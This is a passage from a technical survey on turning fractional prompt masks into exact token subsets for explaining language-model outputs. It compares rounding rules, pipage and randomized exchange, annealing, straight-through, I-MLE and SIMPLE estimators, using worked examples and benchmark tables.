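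At 50 passes a second, 40,000 passes take about 13 minutes. With any of the rules, one more pass measures the fit of the final mask.

### Thresholds and top-k

The number of tokens a threshold keeps doesn't depend on the budget. It kept none in the earlier example of ten tokens with entries of 0.2, and it would keep seven tokens with entries of 0.7 even if the budget were five. Top-k always meets the budget but, like a threshold, treats each entry separately.

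An invented example shows what can go wrong. A prompt has four tokens, A, B, C and D, and the question is which two to keep. A and B together give a fit of 0.9, and so do C and D. Any set that contains neither pair gives 0. If $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are the probabilities of keeping the tokens, the average fit is

$$F=0.9\,(ab+cd-abcd).$$

With every probability at 0.5, the average fit is 0.394. The gradient is the same for all four tokens, so it gives no direction to a search that must keep the sum at 2. Suppose sampling noise moves the values to 0.52, 0.48, 0.51 and 0.49, and the search stops there. The average fit only falls to 0.393, but top-k and the threshold both pick A and C, which have a fit of 0.

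For text, an alternative is to choose a run of neighbouring words. Jain and colleagues compared the two approaches in FRESH, a method for building classifiers that give explanations with their predictions. A first classifier gives every word an importance score, based on its attention weights or gradients. FRESH then keeps either the top $k$ words or the span of $k$ words with the highest total score, and a second classifier learns to predict the label from those words alone. They set $k$ to between 10 and 30 percent of each text's length, depending on the dataset.

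The span rule solves the example if A, B, C and D are adjacent in that order. The spans A–B and C–D tie for the highest total, 1.00, and either gives a fit of 0.9. If the order is A, C, B, D instead, the best span is A–C and the fit is again 0.

On five datasets, the choice between spans and top-k changed FRESH's F1 score by at most 5 points, and neither was consistently better. The best version on each dataset scored between 1 and 9 points below a classifier that read the full text. People found the spans easier to read, especially on a reading-comprehension dataset, where they rated spans 3.68 out of 5 and separate words 2.50.

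The second classifier trains on the shortened texts and can adapt to whatever the rule leaves out, so these results don't measure a rounding loss. Someone who wants to explain an existing model can't retrain it this way. Jain and colleagues also compared FRESH with two earlier methods, one by Lei and colleagues and one by Bastings and colleagues. They had to impose a fixed length on both, because both tended to select either the whole text or nothing.

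### When top-k works well

Top-k can come very close to the best possible answer. One example is choosing the vocabulary of a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. *Tokenisation via Convex Relaxations* (Tempus, Whittington and colleagues, 2026) is about finding a vocabulary of a given size that splits a large collection of text into as few tokens as possible. This is NP-hard, so the paper lets each candidate token's entry take any value between 0 and 1. The relaxed problem is a linear program, which a solver can solve almost exactly.

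They tried three ways of rounding the solution. The first is top-k, and the second divides each entry by the token's length before ranking, which favours short tokens. The third keeps only entries of at least 0.999 and usually leaves part of the budget unused. The table shows how many more tokens the text needs after rounding than in the relaxed solution.

| Vocabulary size | Top-k | Adjusted for length | Only entries near 1 |
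|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.86% | 4.86% | 22.63% |
| 32,768 | 0.07% | 1.11% | 3.95% |
| 131,072 | 0.23% | 0.01% | 0.41% |
| 262,144 | 0.00% | 0.07% | 0.30% |

The two figures in the third row may have been swapped. The length-adjusted rule appears to beat top-k there, but on a sample of the same text, the paper reports slightly fewer tokens per line for top-k.

The choice of rounding rule matters a lot at the smallest size. There, byte-pair encoding, the standard greedy method, uses 3.35 percent more tokens than the relaxed solution and beats two of the three rounding rules. The differences shrink as the relaxed solution becomes less fractional. Entries equal to 1 fill 66 percent of the budget at the smallest size and 91 percent at the largest.

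There are three reasons not to expect gaps this small for prompt masks. First, the solver finds the best relaxed solution, but gradient descent on a prompt mask may stop at a poor one. Second, Tempus and colleagues recompute the best way to split the text after choosing the vocabulary, which reduces the error from rounding. A prompt mask has no second set of variables to adjust. Third, one bad choice has little effect in a vocabulary of thousands of tokens, but it can reduce the fit to 0 in an explanation of two tokens.

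Another advantage of the linear program is that no vocabulary of the given size can score better than the relaxed solution. The gap between the relaxed and rounded scores is therefore an upper limit on how far the rounded vocabulary is from the best one. A prompt mask found by gradient descent gives no such limit, because the search may have missed a better mask.

### Sampling many masks

If the entries are keep probabilities, the analyst can draw masks from them, discard those over the budget, run the model on the rest and keep the best. Karalias and Loukas (2020), in *Erdős Goes Neural*, note that if each draw is good with probability $t$, then $R$ draws include at least one good mask with probability at least $1-(1-t)^R$.

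In the four-token example with all probabilities at 0.5, there are 16 equally likely masks. Seven of them have a fit of 0.9, but five of those seven keep three or four tokens, so the average fit of 0.394 comes mostly from masks that exceed the budget. Only {A, B} and {C, D} are acceptable, so $t$ is 0.125, and the chance of drawing at least one of them in 20 draws is 93 percent. Drawing only masks with exactly two tokens raises $t$ to one third, and the chance is then 98 percent in ten draws.

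On longer prompts, sampling works only if the search has concentrated the probability on a few tokens. Suppose the right subset is five of 200 tokens. If each of the five has a probability of 0.8 and the other 195 have probabilities that sum to 1, spread evenly, about 12 percent of draws select exactly the right set. If each of the 200 has a probability of 0.025, sampling is no better than guessing, and the chance of drawing all five is about one in 100 million.

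The entries of a mask from a scaling relaxation are scaling factors, not probabilities. An analyst can still sample tokens with them, but the optimiser's fit for the fractional mask does not indicate the average fit of the sampled subsets.

### Fixing one token at a time

If there is no budget, setting each token's keep probability in turn to the better of 0 and 1 never lowers the average fit, because the average fit is linear in each probability (see the last section). Computer scientists call this the method of conditional expectation. Karalias and Loukas used it to solve problems on graphs, with a neural network that gives each node a probability of belonging to the answer. The next table applies the method to the four-token example, with every keep probability starting at 0.5 and a penalty of 0.2 per kept token in place of a budget. The starting average, including the penalty, is −0.006.

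| Token | Average if kept | Average if removed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.063 | −0.075 | keep |
| B | 0.300 | −0.175 | keep |
| C | 0.200 | 0.400 | remove |
| D | 0.300 | 0.500 | remove |

The average rises at every step, and the method ends with A and B.

The guarantee does not hold under a fixed budget. Suppose there is no penalty and the method considers the tokens in the order A, C, B, D. Keeping A raises the average fit from 0.394 to 0.563, and keeping C raises it to 0.675. Those averages assume that B and D still have an even chance of being kept. But A and C fill the budget, so the method has to remove B and D, and the fit falls to 0.

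Karalias and Loukas restore the guarantee by adding a penalty for every draw that breaks the constraint. They minimise a cost, which in the example can be 0.9 minus the fit, and the penalty must exceed the highest possible cost. With a penalty of 1, the starting average is 0.819, of which 0.506 comes from the cost and 0.313 from the penalty on draws that keep more than two tokens. Taking the tokens in the same order, the method now removes A, keeps C, removes B and keeps D.

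We can predict this success from the starting average alone. No step raises the average, so the final mask's total is at most 0.819. Breaking the budget would make the total at least 1, so the mask must be within budget. A total of 0.9 is also too high, so the mask's fit must be 0.9.

This argument requires the starting average to be smaller than the penalty. If each of 200 tokens is selected with probability 0.025 and the budget is five tokens, 38 percent of draws exceed the budget. With the same costs and penalty as before, the average fit would have to be above 0.28 to meet the requirement, which is unlikely when the probability is spread over so many tokens. Karalias and Loukas also describe a version that rescales the probabilities to meet the constraint on average, but rounding them one at a time can then guarantee either a low cost or that the constraint is met, not both.

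The averages are also hard to compute. For one of Karalias and Loukas's problems, finding the largest clique in a graph, the average is a sum over pairs of nodes and has an exact formula. No such formula exists for a language model, so the analyst has to estimate each average from a sample. If an estimate can be off by 0.02, a decision between two close averages can lose about that much. Over 200 decisions the losses could add up to 4, but a probability can't fall by more than 1, so the formal guarantee rules nothing out. In practice most errors will be smaller, and some decisions will be too clear for sampling noise to change.

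### Relaxations that are safe to round

*Unsupervised Learning for Combinatorial Optimization with Principled Objective Relaxation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) avoids the averages by putting a condition on the relaxation itself. The method rounds one entry at a time by comparing the relaxed objective with that entry set to 0 and to 1, leaving the other entries fractional. For a prompt mask, that would take two forward passes per token, or 400 for a 200-token prompt.

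Rounding this way provably never increases the cost if the relaxation is entry-wise concave. This means that when one entry varies and the others stay fixed, the cost between 0 and 1 lies on or above the straight line joining the costs at 0 and 1, so the lowest cost is at 0 or 1. For a fit that we want to maximise, the relaxation must be entry-wise convex, so that the fit between 0 and 1 lies on or below the line.

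When the question is which tokens to keep, the scaling relaxation favours fractional mask entries over 0 or 1. With typical values, a token with a mask entry of 0.2 passes 97 percent of its normalised signal to the first attention layer, compared with 20 percent if the relationship were linear. Suppose the token's contribution to the fit is 0.5 times this share, and the penalty is 0.4 times the mask entry. At 0.2, the token adds 0.485 to the fit and incurs a penalty of 0.08, for a net gain of about 0.4. Keeping it in full gives a net gain of only 0.1 and removing it gives 0, so rounding loses at least 0.3.

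For the remove question, the same simplified model satisfies the condition. The output's probability stays high until the mask entry is close to 0, so the drop in probability lies below the straight line, and rounding the entry to whichever of 0 or 1 scores better loses nothing. The model leaves out how later layers respond to the scaled embedding, and the result doesn't help the optimiser find a good mask.

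Wang and colleagues also prove that every function of 0-or-1 entries has a relaxation that is exactly linear in each entry. They construct one, the average fit $F$, but its formula has $2^n$ terms, which makes it impractical. They instead train neural networks with a suitable structure to approximate the objective. On problems including resource allocation in circuit design, this worked much better than naive relaxation, reinforcement learning or Gumbel-softmax. They did not test it on explanations, and training an approximation for one model and prompt would require many forward passes.

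### Exchanging probability between two tokens

A budget makes it natural to change two entries at once, raising one by as much as the other falls. Ageev and Sviridenko (1999), in *An Approximation Algorithm for Hypergraph Max k-Cut with Given Sizes of Parts*, describe a method of this kind, which they call pipage rounding. They used it to divide the nodes of a network into groups of fixed sizes. For a prompt mask whose entries add up to $k$, the steps are:

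1. Choose two tokens $i$ and $j$ with fractional entries.
2. Raise $\pi_i$ and lower $\pi_j$ by the same amount until one of them reaches 0 or 1, and record the average fit.
3. Go back and do the reverse, lowering $\pi_i$ and raising $\pi_j$.
4. Keep whichever result has the higher average, and repeat until no entry is fractional.

Each exchange sets at least one token's mask value to 0 or 1 and leaves the sum of the values unchanged, so 200 tokens need at most 199 exchanges. The resulting mask always has exactly $k$ tokens.

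In the four-token example, the outcome depends on which tokens exchange probability first. Starting from 0.5, the two possibilities look like this:

| First exchange | Average after it | Second exchange | Final tokens | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with C | 0.45 | B with D | A and B | 0.9 |
| A with B | 0.225 | C with D | A and C | 0 |

In the first row, A goes to 1 and C to 0. Swapping their roles would give the same average and lead to C and D instead. In the second row, whichever direction the method takes, one of A and B has to go to 0, which breaks up that pair. The same then happens to C and D.

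Pairwise rounding works on the noisy values where top-k failed if A and C are paired first. The mask starts with A at 0.52, B at 0.48, C at 0.51 and D at 0.49. The better direction for the first pair raises C to 1 and lowers A to 0.03, which gives an average fit of 0.448. Moving B's 0.48 to D raises the average to 0.873, and moving A's remaining 0.03 to D selects C and D, with a fit of 0.9.

### Substitutes and complements

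Whether an exchange is safe depends on the interaction between the two tokens. Let $F_i$ be the rate at which the average fit rises with $\pi_i$, and let $F_{ij}$ be the average interaction between $i$ and $j$, which is positive if they add more together than separately. Moving an amount $t$ from $j$ to $i$ changes the average fit by

$$t\,(F_i-F_j)-t^2F_{ij}.$$

If $F_{ij}$ is zero or negative, the second term can't reduce the fit. The first term is positive in one direction and negative in the other, or zero in both, so at least one direction doesn't reduce the fit. If $F_{ij}$ is positive, the second term reduces the fit in both directions. In the example, the interaction between A and C is −0.225, so moving 0.5 adds 0.056 to the average. The interaction between A and B is 0.675, so the same move subtracts 0.169.

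Tokens with a negative interaction are substitutes, because having one makes the other less useful. Tokens with a positive interaction are complements. A fit function is submodular if a token never adds more to a larger set than it adds to a smaller set contained in it:

$$f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\ \ge\ f(T\cup\{i\})-f(T)\qquad\text{whenever } S\subseteq T \text{ and } i\notin T.$$

Under this condition no two tokens are complements, so every exchange has a safe direction. *Dependent Randomized Rounding for Matroid Polytopes and Applications* (Chekuri, Vondrák and Zenklusen, 2009) credits Calinescu and colleagues with connecting pipage rounding to submodular functions, for a family of constraints that includes a fixed budget.

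For submodular functions, the fractional optimum within the budget is also no higher than the best 0-or-1 mask. The survey *Submodular Functions* (2009) derives this from pipage rounding, which turns any fractional solution into a 0-or-1 mask that is at least as good. When tokens are complements, the fractional optimum can be higher. Suppose a fit of 1 requires both A and B, but the budget is one token. Giving each token a probability of 0.5 yields an average fit of 0.25, but either token alone yields 0, so any rounding rule that stays within the budget loses the 0.25.

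Ageev and Sviridenko show the same limitation for a relaxation of their problem. They divide a large network, in which every two nodes are linked, into two equal groups. The relaxed solution counts all the links as running between the groups, but only about half do in any real division.

### Exchanging at random

The exchange method also has a version that needs no forward passes. It chooses between the two directions at random instead of comparing them, using probabilities that leave each entry unchanged on average. *A Sharp Barrier of Consistent Submodular Maximization* (2026) states that, for a fixed budget, each token is in the final set with probability equal to its original entry, the set never exceeds the budget, and the expected fit is at least $F$ for any submodular function.

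In the example, which isn't submodular, exchanging A with C and B with D at random gives an expected fit of 0.45, while exchanging A with B and C with D gives 0. If the partners are also chosen at random, all six pairs of tokens are equally likely, and the expected fit is 0.30, below the original 0.394.

Chekuri and colleagues prove that, for any group of tokens, the chance that random exchange keeps the whole group is at most the product of the tokens' separate probabilities. This makes the size of the final set predictable, but it also helps explain the danger, because A and B are no more likely to survive together than they would be with independent draws.

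Even when the expected fit is guaranteed, a single draw can fit much worse. Chekuri and colleagues also introduce swap rounding, a related method that merges complete sets instead of exchanging probability between fractional entries, and they bound the chance of a bad result when the function is submodular and adding tokens never lowers it. The bound is weak for short explanations. If the best five tokens raise the fit from 0 to 0.8, the bound still allows an 86 percent chance of losing half of the starting average. It is safer to round several times and test each result, which takes one forward pass per result.

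### The two questions reverse the interactions

If two tokens are substitutes for the keep question, they are complements for the remove question, as long as every other token has the same status in both. The remove question measures the drop from the original probability, so the same probabilities enter with a minus sign, which reverses the sign of the interaction between the two tokens.

Two copies of the same fact, for example, are substitutes when we choose what to keep and complements when we choose what to remove. The same is true of "doctor" and "patient" in the story prompt. Moving probability from one word to the other is therefore safe when we choose what to keep, but it can worsen the fit when we choose what to remove.

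The four-token example shows the reverse. A and B are complements for the keep question, but removing either one breaks the pair. If the full prompt has a probability of 0.9, removing A and C lowers it to 0. So A and C, which top-k wrongly chose to keep, are a perfect answer to the remove question.

A prompt can contain both repeated facts and phrases that matter only as a whole, so neither question guarantees safe exchanges throughout. An analyst can estimate the average fit for both directions before accepting an exchange, and try another partner if both lower it. But 200 fractional tokens form 19,900 possible pairs, and in the case of A and B with a budget of one, the only available exchange lowers the average fit.

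## Keeping the mask discrete while using gradients

Rounding worsens the fit because the search has optimised a fractional mask, while an explanation must either include or exclude each token. The search can avoid this by driving the fractional entries to 0 or 1 before it ends, or by giving the model a 0-or-1 mask at every step and using fractional scores only for the gradient.

### Penalties on fractional entries

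A penalty on the sum of the mask entries rewards fractions, because ten tokens at 0.2 cost no more than two whole ones. De Cao and colleagues instead limit the number of non-zero entries, $C_0(m)$, in their search for neurons that control a verb's number. Ten entries of 0.2 then count as ten. They choose the penalty weight automatically by solving

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \min_{m}\ \mathcal{L}(m)+\lambda\,(C_0(m)-\alpha),$$

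where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is the target. The weight $\lambda$ rises while the mask uses too many neurons and falls when it uses fewer than the target. Gradient descent can't use the count directly, so they replace it with the expected count under Hard Concrete sampling.

Counting nonzero entries stops partial entries from getting a smaller penalty, but it penalizes 0.5 and 1 equally, so it does not push an entry from one value to the other. Huang and colleagues, who prune components of language models, add a term that penalizes fractional scores directly. For scores $s_i$ between 0 and 1, the term is proportional to the average of $s_i(1-s_i)$. This product is zero when $s_i$ is 0 or 1 and largest when $s_i$ is 0.5.

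On a prompt mask, the weight of such a term would be hard to choose. Take the simplified scaling relaxation used before, with $r=0.02$ and $\epsilon=10^{-6}$. A token adds 0.5 times the share of its signal that passes, and costs 0.4 times its mask entry, so keeping it in full is worth 0.1. Now subtract $c\,m(1-m)$:

- With $c=1$, an entry that starts at 0.2 settles at about 0.09. It looks almost removed, but the first attention layer still receives 87 percent of the token's normalised signal, and rounding the entry to 0 costs 0.43 in fit.
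- With $c=10$, the entry does go to 0, but so does every entry that starts below about 0.52. The penalty has become a threshold, and it removes a token that was worth keeping.

Raising the weight slowly is a compromise, since the other tokens can adjust while one token's entry moves to 0 or 1.

Huang and colleagues prove that their final mask meets its budget exactly if the scores end up close to 0 or 1. The theorem guarantees only a stationary point, which need not be the best mask. Their penalty also applies to a separate score for each component rather than to the multiplier that the model uses, so a component can count as fully kept while its multiplier is 0.3. This is harmless for pruning, because the multiplier can be folded into the model's weights afterwards, but a prompt has no place to store it.

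### Lowering the temperature

Lowering a temperature $T$ hardens the mask without an extra penalty. Each token has an unrestricted score $w_i$, and its mask entry is $m_i=\sigma(w_i/T)$. As $T$ falls, the same nonzero score gives an entry closer to 0 or 1. The gradient with respect to $w_i$ is the gradient with respect to $m_i$ multiplied by $m_i(1-m_i)/T$.

| Score $w$ | Entry at $T=1$ | Multiplier at $T=1$ | Entry at $T=0.1$ | Multiplier at $T=0.1$ |
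|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.249 | 0.731 | 1.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.235 | 0.993 | 0.066 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 divides the gradient for a score of 1 by more than 400, so the token is effectively fixed, even if changes elsewhere in the mask have made it useless. An undecided token, with a score of 0.1, gets a gradient eight times larger than before, and its mask value may jump. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each gradient by its recent size, which offsets some of the shrinkage but also amplifies noise. Slower cooling gives tokens longer to respond to one another but takes more forward and backward passes.

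Several methods apply cooling to subsets of a fixed size. L2X (Chen and colleagues, 2018) and SoftSub (Xie and Ermon, 2019) both draw relaxed subsets of $k$ words. Paulus, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Estimation with Stochastic Softmax Tricks*, give a general recipe for such methods. They add random noise to the words' scores to get values $U$, and then solve

$$X_T=\arg\max_{x\in P}\ U^{\top}x-T\,f(x).$$

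The set $P$ contains all averages of $k$-word masks, so the entries of $x$ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to $k$. The function $f$ is smallest for evenly spread masks, and it makes the solution change smoothly as the scores change. Without $f$, the solution would be the top $k$ words by noisy score.

Paulus and colleagues prove that the soft mask $X_T$ approaches the exact top-k mask as the temperature $T$ falls to 0. If the loss is bounded and continuous, its average over soft masks also approaches its average over exact masks. At any temperature above 0, though, the gradient is that of the average loss over soft masks. They train with soft masks, test with exact ones, and choose the temperature by its results on validation data. Their proof doesn't establish how much rounding the masks changes the loss at that temperature.

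### Straight-through estimation

An exact top-k mask has no useful gradient, for the same reason that a random 0-or-1 draw has none. Straight-through estimation runs the model on the exact mask, then computes the backward pass as if the mask were soft.

A recent example is Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They add a vector representing a concept to a model's internal state at one of ten token positions, and ask the model which position changed, if any. To find the attention heads that determine whether the model reports a change, they search for a set of $k$ heads whose outputs they can replace to produce or suppress the report. The mask entry for a head with soft score $s$ is

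$$m=\mathrm{hard}(s)+s-\mathrm{stopgrad}(s).$$

Here $\mathrm{hard}(s)$ is 1 if the score is among the $k$ highest and 0 otherwise. The function $\mathrm{stopgrad}$ returns its input unchanged but has a gradient of zero. In the forward pass, the last two terms cancel, so the mask has exactly $k$ ones. In the backward pass, only the middle term, $s$, has a nonzero gradient.

The soft score is $\sigma(w/T)$. $w$ starts very close to 0, and $T$ falls geometrically from 1.0 to 0.1. Zou and colleagues train only $w$, for two passes over the training data, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.003. They learn one mask for many examples, whereas a prompt explanation needs a new mask for every prompt.

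They tried sizes from 1 to 64 heads and compared each learned mask with random sets from the same layers. The smallest size at which the learned masks beat random ones in both directions on all three models was 32 heads, or 3 to 4 percent of each model's total. At 16 heads, at least one comparison showed no clear advantage. Perhaps no set of 16 heads has a large effect, or perhaps the search missed one that does.

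The straight-through gradient is biased because it depends on how the model responds to fractional masks, which never occur in the discrete problem. Suppose a token has mask entry $m$, and the fit is $m$ in one model and $m^2$ in another. In both models the fit is 0 without the token and 1 with it, so the discrete problem is the same and the token's true effect is 1. But in the second model, the gradient is 2 when the token is present and 0 when it is absent.

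Normalisation makes this much worse for masks that multiply an embedding. With the typical values above, the share of a token's signal that reaches the first attention layer has a slope of 20 at a mask entry of 0 and 0.0025 at an entry of 1. If two tokens are equally important, the absent one therefore appears 8,000 times as influential as the present one, so the search may keep swapping tokens needlessly. Gradients that bypass the normalisation will weaken this effect.

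Blending a token's embedding towards a mask token's embedding largely avoids the imbalance if the two have similar lengths. Zou and colleagues' masks blend two versions of a head's output. The model adds the result to many other terms before it normalises, so the distortion there should also be smaller.

### Comparing two subsets

Implicit maximum likelihood estimation (I-MLE), which Niepert, Minervini and Franceschi proposed in 2021, gets its gradient from the difference between two exact subsets. Minervini, Franceschi and Niepert (2022), in *Adaptive Perturbation-Based Gradient Estimation for Discrete Latent Variable Models*, give the formula, here for a single draw:

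$$\frac1\lambda\Bigl[\mathrm{top}_k(\theta+\varepsilon)-\mathrm{top}_k\bigl(\theta+\varepsilon-\lambda\nabla_z f(z)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The scores are $\theta$, the random noise is $\varepsilon$, and $\lambda$ is now a step size. The model receives the first subset, $z$, as its mask. A backward pass gives $\nabla_z f(z)$, the gradient of the loss with respect to each mask entry. The method then shifts every score in the direction that should lower the loss and selects a second subset without running the model again.

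Suppose three tokens have noisy scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, the budget is one token, and the backward pass returns the gradients 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2. With $\lambda=0.1$ the shifted scores are 0.95, 0.83 and 0.08. The first token still has the highest score, so the selected subset doesn't change and the estimate is zero for every token. With $\lambda=1$ the shifted scores are 0.5, 1.1 and −0.1, and the second token is selected instead. The estimate is then $(1,-1,0)$, so gradient descent lowers the first token's score and raises the second's. Any $\lambda$ below 0.25 gives no update.

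A small step thus wastes most of the model runs, while a large one increases the bias. The adaptive version (AIMLE) tracks the average number of non-zero entries in the estimate per example. It enlarges the step when this average is at most one and reduces it otherwise. It also shifts the scores in both directions and compares the two results, which approximates a derivative better than a shift in one direction.

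### Sampling exactly k tokens

Ahmed, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *SIMPLE*, draw exact subsets of size $k$ and calculate exactly how each token's chance of selection depends on the scores. Each token has a probability $p_i=\sigma(\theta_i)$ of being chosen independently, and the method keeps only the outcomes with exactly $k$ tokens. The probability of such an outcome comes from a table that adds one token at a time:

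$$a_{i,j}=a_{i-1,j}\,(1-p_i)+a_{i-1,j-1}\,p_i$$

The probability of choosing $j$ of the first $i$ tokens is $a_{i,j}$. Filling a table of these probabilities for 200 tokens and a budget of five takes about 1,000 updates, even though there are 2.5 billion five-token subsets.

For example, if three tokens have $p=(2/3,\,1/2,\,1/2)$, their odds of being chosen are 2, 1 and 1. With $k=1$, the selection probabilities are proportional to these odds, so they are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. With $k=2$, each pair's probability is proportional to the product of its two tokens' odds. The pairs (1, 2) and (1, 3) each have probability 0.4, and the pair (2, 3) has probability 0.2. Token 1 is therefore in the chosen pair with probability 0.8, and tokens 2 and 3 with probability 0.6 each.

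One step with $k=2$ runs as follows:

1. Draw a pair. Suppose the draw gives tokens 1 and 2.
2. Run the model on the exact mask (1,1,0).
3. Run a backward pass to get the gradient of the fit for each mask entry, say 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. The model would apparently benefit from token 3.
4. Multiply by the matrix of derivatives of the selection chances with respect to the scores:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.16&-0.08&-0.08\\-0.08&0.24&-0.16\\-0.08&-0.16&0.24\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.1\\0.1\\0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.04\\-0.08\\0.12\end{pmatrix}$$

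5. Add a multiple of the result to the scores. With a step size of 5, the selection chances become 0.77, 0.44 and 0.79, and the probability of drawing tokens 1 and 3 rises from 0.40 to 0.56.

Each row of the matrix adds up to zero because the budget is fixed, so making one token more likely makes others less likely. In practice, automatic differentiation computes the product in step 4 without building the matrix.

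The selection probabilities and their derivatives are exact, but step 3 still uses a straight-through gradient, so it has the bias described above. Ahmed and colleagues measured the gradient's remaining error on a problem with 10 items and a budget of 5, which has only 252 subsets, so they could compute the true gradient. SIMPLE had less bias and less variance than both SoftSub and I-MLE. The score-function estimator had no bias but high variance. I-MLE's samples were nearly always the single most probable subset, which gave it low variance and high bias.

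This test is easy in an important respect because the items don't interact. The loss was the squared distance between the mask and a fixed vector, which for 0-or-1 masks is a sum of separate contributions from each item, so picking the best items separately would solve the problem. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about prompts like the one with "doctor" and "patient".

All the methods so far need a gradient for the mask entries, so they need a removal rule with a fractional version. Deletion has none, because a token cannot be partly cut out of a sequence. *Leveraging Recursive Gumbel-Max Trick for Approximate Inference in Combinatorial Spaces* (Struminsky, Gadetsky and colleagues, 2021) avoids this requirement by using score-function gradients for top-k selection. The method draws $k$ tokens one after another, each with probability proportional to its weight among the tokens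 left. Computing the probability of a subset would require summing over every order in which its tokens could be drawn, about 1.3 trillion orders for a subset of 15 tokens. The method instead uses the probability of the order actually drawn, which is quick to compute and leaves the gradient estimate unbiased.

### The beer-review test

Most of these methods are tested on the same BeerAdvocate reviews, which rate a beer's appearance, aroma, palate and taste separately. As in the work of Lei and colleagues, one network selects words and a second predicts a rating from them, but the selector must choose exactly 5, 10 or 15 words. The two networks train on 80,000 reviews for appearance and 70,000 for each of the other aspects. The error is the mean squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Subset precision is the percentage of selected words that fall in passages people marked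 for the aspect being rated.

Ahmed and colleagues report these results for aroma, with errors multiplied by 100:

| Method | Error, 5 words | Error, 10 words | Error, 15 words | Precision, 5 words | Precision, 10 words | Precision, 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 5.75 ± 0.30 | 6.68 ± 1.08 | 7.71 ± 0.64 | 33.6 ± 6.9 | 26.7 ± 9.4 | 23.5 ± 10.9 |
| SoftSub | 2.57 ± 0.12 | 2.67 ± 0.14 | 2.52 ± 0.07 | 54.1 ± 6.3 | 44.4 ± 2.3 | 37.8 ± 1.7 |
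| I-MLE | 2.62 ± 0.05 | 2.71 ± 0.10 | 2.91 ± 0.18 | 54.8 ± 2.5 | 48.0 ± 2.3 | 39.6 ± 2.1 |
| SIMPLE | 2.27 ± 0.05 | 2.23 ± 0.03 | 3.20 ± 0.04 | 57.3 ± 3.0 | 47.2 ± 2.1 | 53.2 ± 1.1 |

SIMPLE has the lowest error with 5 and 10 words, but at those sizes its precision is within the spread of I-MLE's. With 15 words, it has a higher error than SoftSub but much better precision. Strangely, its error rises by almost half when the second network gets five more words.

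Minervini and colleagues ran a similar comparison that includes straight-through estimation. The spreads are standard deviations over ten models, and the I-MLE and AIMLE rows show results for the versions that shift the scores in both directions.

| Method | Error, 5 words | Error, 10 words | Error, 15 words | Precision, 5 words | Precision, 10 words | Precision, 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
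| SoftSub | 2.52 ± 0.09 | 2.54 ± 0.04 | 2.71 ± 0.04 | 55.5 ± 2.3 | 44.5 ± 3.0 | 37.2 ± 1.4 |
| Stochastic softmax tricks | 4.79 ± 0.49 | 5.21 ± 0.30 | 5.79 ± 0.52 | 56.9 ± 3.8 | 24.3 ± 12.5 | 24.6 ± 9.8 |
| Straight-through | 4.66 ± 0.05 | 4.31 ± 0.04 | 4.06 ± 0.05 | 44.6 ± 0.5 | 39.6 ± 0.3 | 36.3 ± 0.2 |
| I-MLE | 2.27 ± 0.05 | 2.26 ± 0.04 | 2.51 ± 0.40 | 50.9 ± 5.5 | 45.3 ± 3.1 | 40.1 ± 7.2 |
| AIMLE | 2.39 ± 0.05 | 2.42 ± 0.06 | 2.47 ± 0.03 | 62.1 ± 2.1 | 53.3 ± 2.3 | 47.1 ± 2.9 |

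Straight-through estimation gives the second network exact subsets throughout training, but when five words are selected, its error is almost twice that of SoftSub, which trains on fractional subsets. Evidently, using an exact mask is not enough for low error if the gradient is poor.

Results from different papers are not comparable. Paulus and colleagues report 2.6 to 2.7 for their method with five words, using a three-layer selector and no model of neighbouring words, compared with 4.79 in the second table. For L2X they report 2.7 ± 0.1, compared with 5.75 in the first table. These discrepancies are larger than most of the differences between methods.

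Paulus and colleagues got their largest improvement by modelling which neighbouring words belong together. When five words were selected, this raised precision from about 60 percent to 67.9 ± 0.6 with the three-layer selector, and from under 30 to 63.1 ± 5.3 with a one-layer selector. The model then chose runs of adjacent words instead of scattered ones. Since the markings cover whole sentences, a run that begins in the right place will score well.

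For prompt attribution, the test has the same weakness as Lei and colleagues' experiment, because the second network was trained alongside the selector rather than being an existing model that someone wanted to explain. All three papers date from 2022 or earlier and use small convolutional networks. Work by Zou and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues applies straight-through gradients to modern language models, but to select model components rather than prompt tokens.

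### An accurate fit for the wrong subset

Straight-through estimation, I-MLE and SIMPLE have no rounding loss by construction if the analyst returns a mask on which the model has run. The simplest way to ensure this is to store the best mask seen during the search, which requires no extra forward passes. Taking the top $k$ scores at the end is riskier after random sampling, because that subset may never have been sampled, and checking it takes one more forward pass. Penalties and cooling remove the loss only if every mask entry ends at exactly 0 or 1.

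The stored mask can still be far from the best one. In the earlier example with tokens A, B, C and D, keeping A and B, or C and D, gives a fit of 0.9, and any other pair gives 0. If a straight-through search starts with scores of 0.52, 0.48, 0.51 and 0.49, its first mask keeps the two highest-scoring tokens, A and C. Adding B or D would complete a pair, so if the model's response to fractional masks matches the average-fit formula, B and D each have a gradient of 0.9, while A and C have a gradient of 0. If each step raises the scores of the tokens with the higher gradient by 0.1, the next mask keeps B and D, the one after that keeps A and C again, and the search alternates between the two forever. It correctly reports a fit of 0 for both masks, which is 0.9 below the best fit.

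Random draws break this cycle, since a third of all pairs are good ones. They help less when the prompt is long and an interaction involves many tokens. Suppose a 200-token prompt states a fact three times, each time in a single token, and we must choose five tokens to remove. The gradient for one copy is informative only if the draw has already removed the other two, so a useful draw must include at least two of the three. If all tokens have equal scores, 300 draws have about a 36 percent chance of including a useful one. With four copies, a useful draw must include at least three, and the chance falls below 1 percent.

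## Searching over token subsets directly

A search that tests only 0-or-1 masks has no rounding loss, but it may miss the best mask. It can test only a few thousand of the billions of possible masks, so its success depends on which ones it tests.

### Adding one token at a time

For their keep question, Vafa and colleagues propose greedy rationalization, which builds an explanation from nothing:

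1. Start with no tokens.
2. Add each remaining token in turn and record the probability of the original output.
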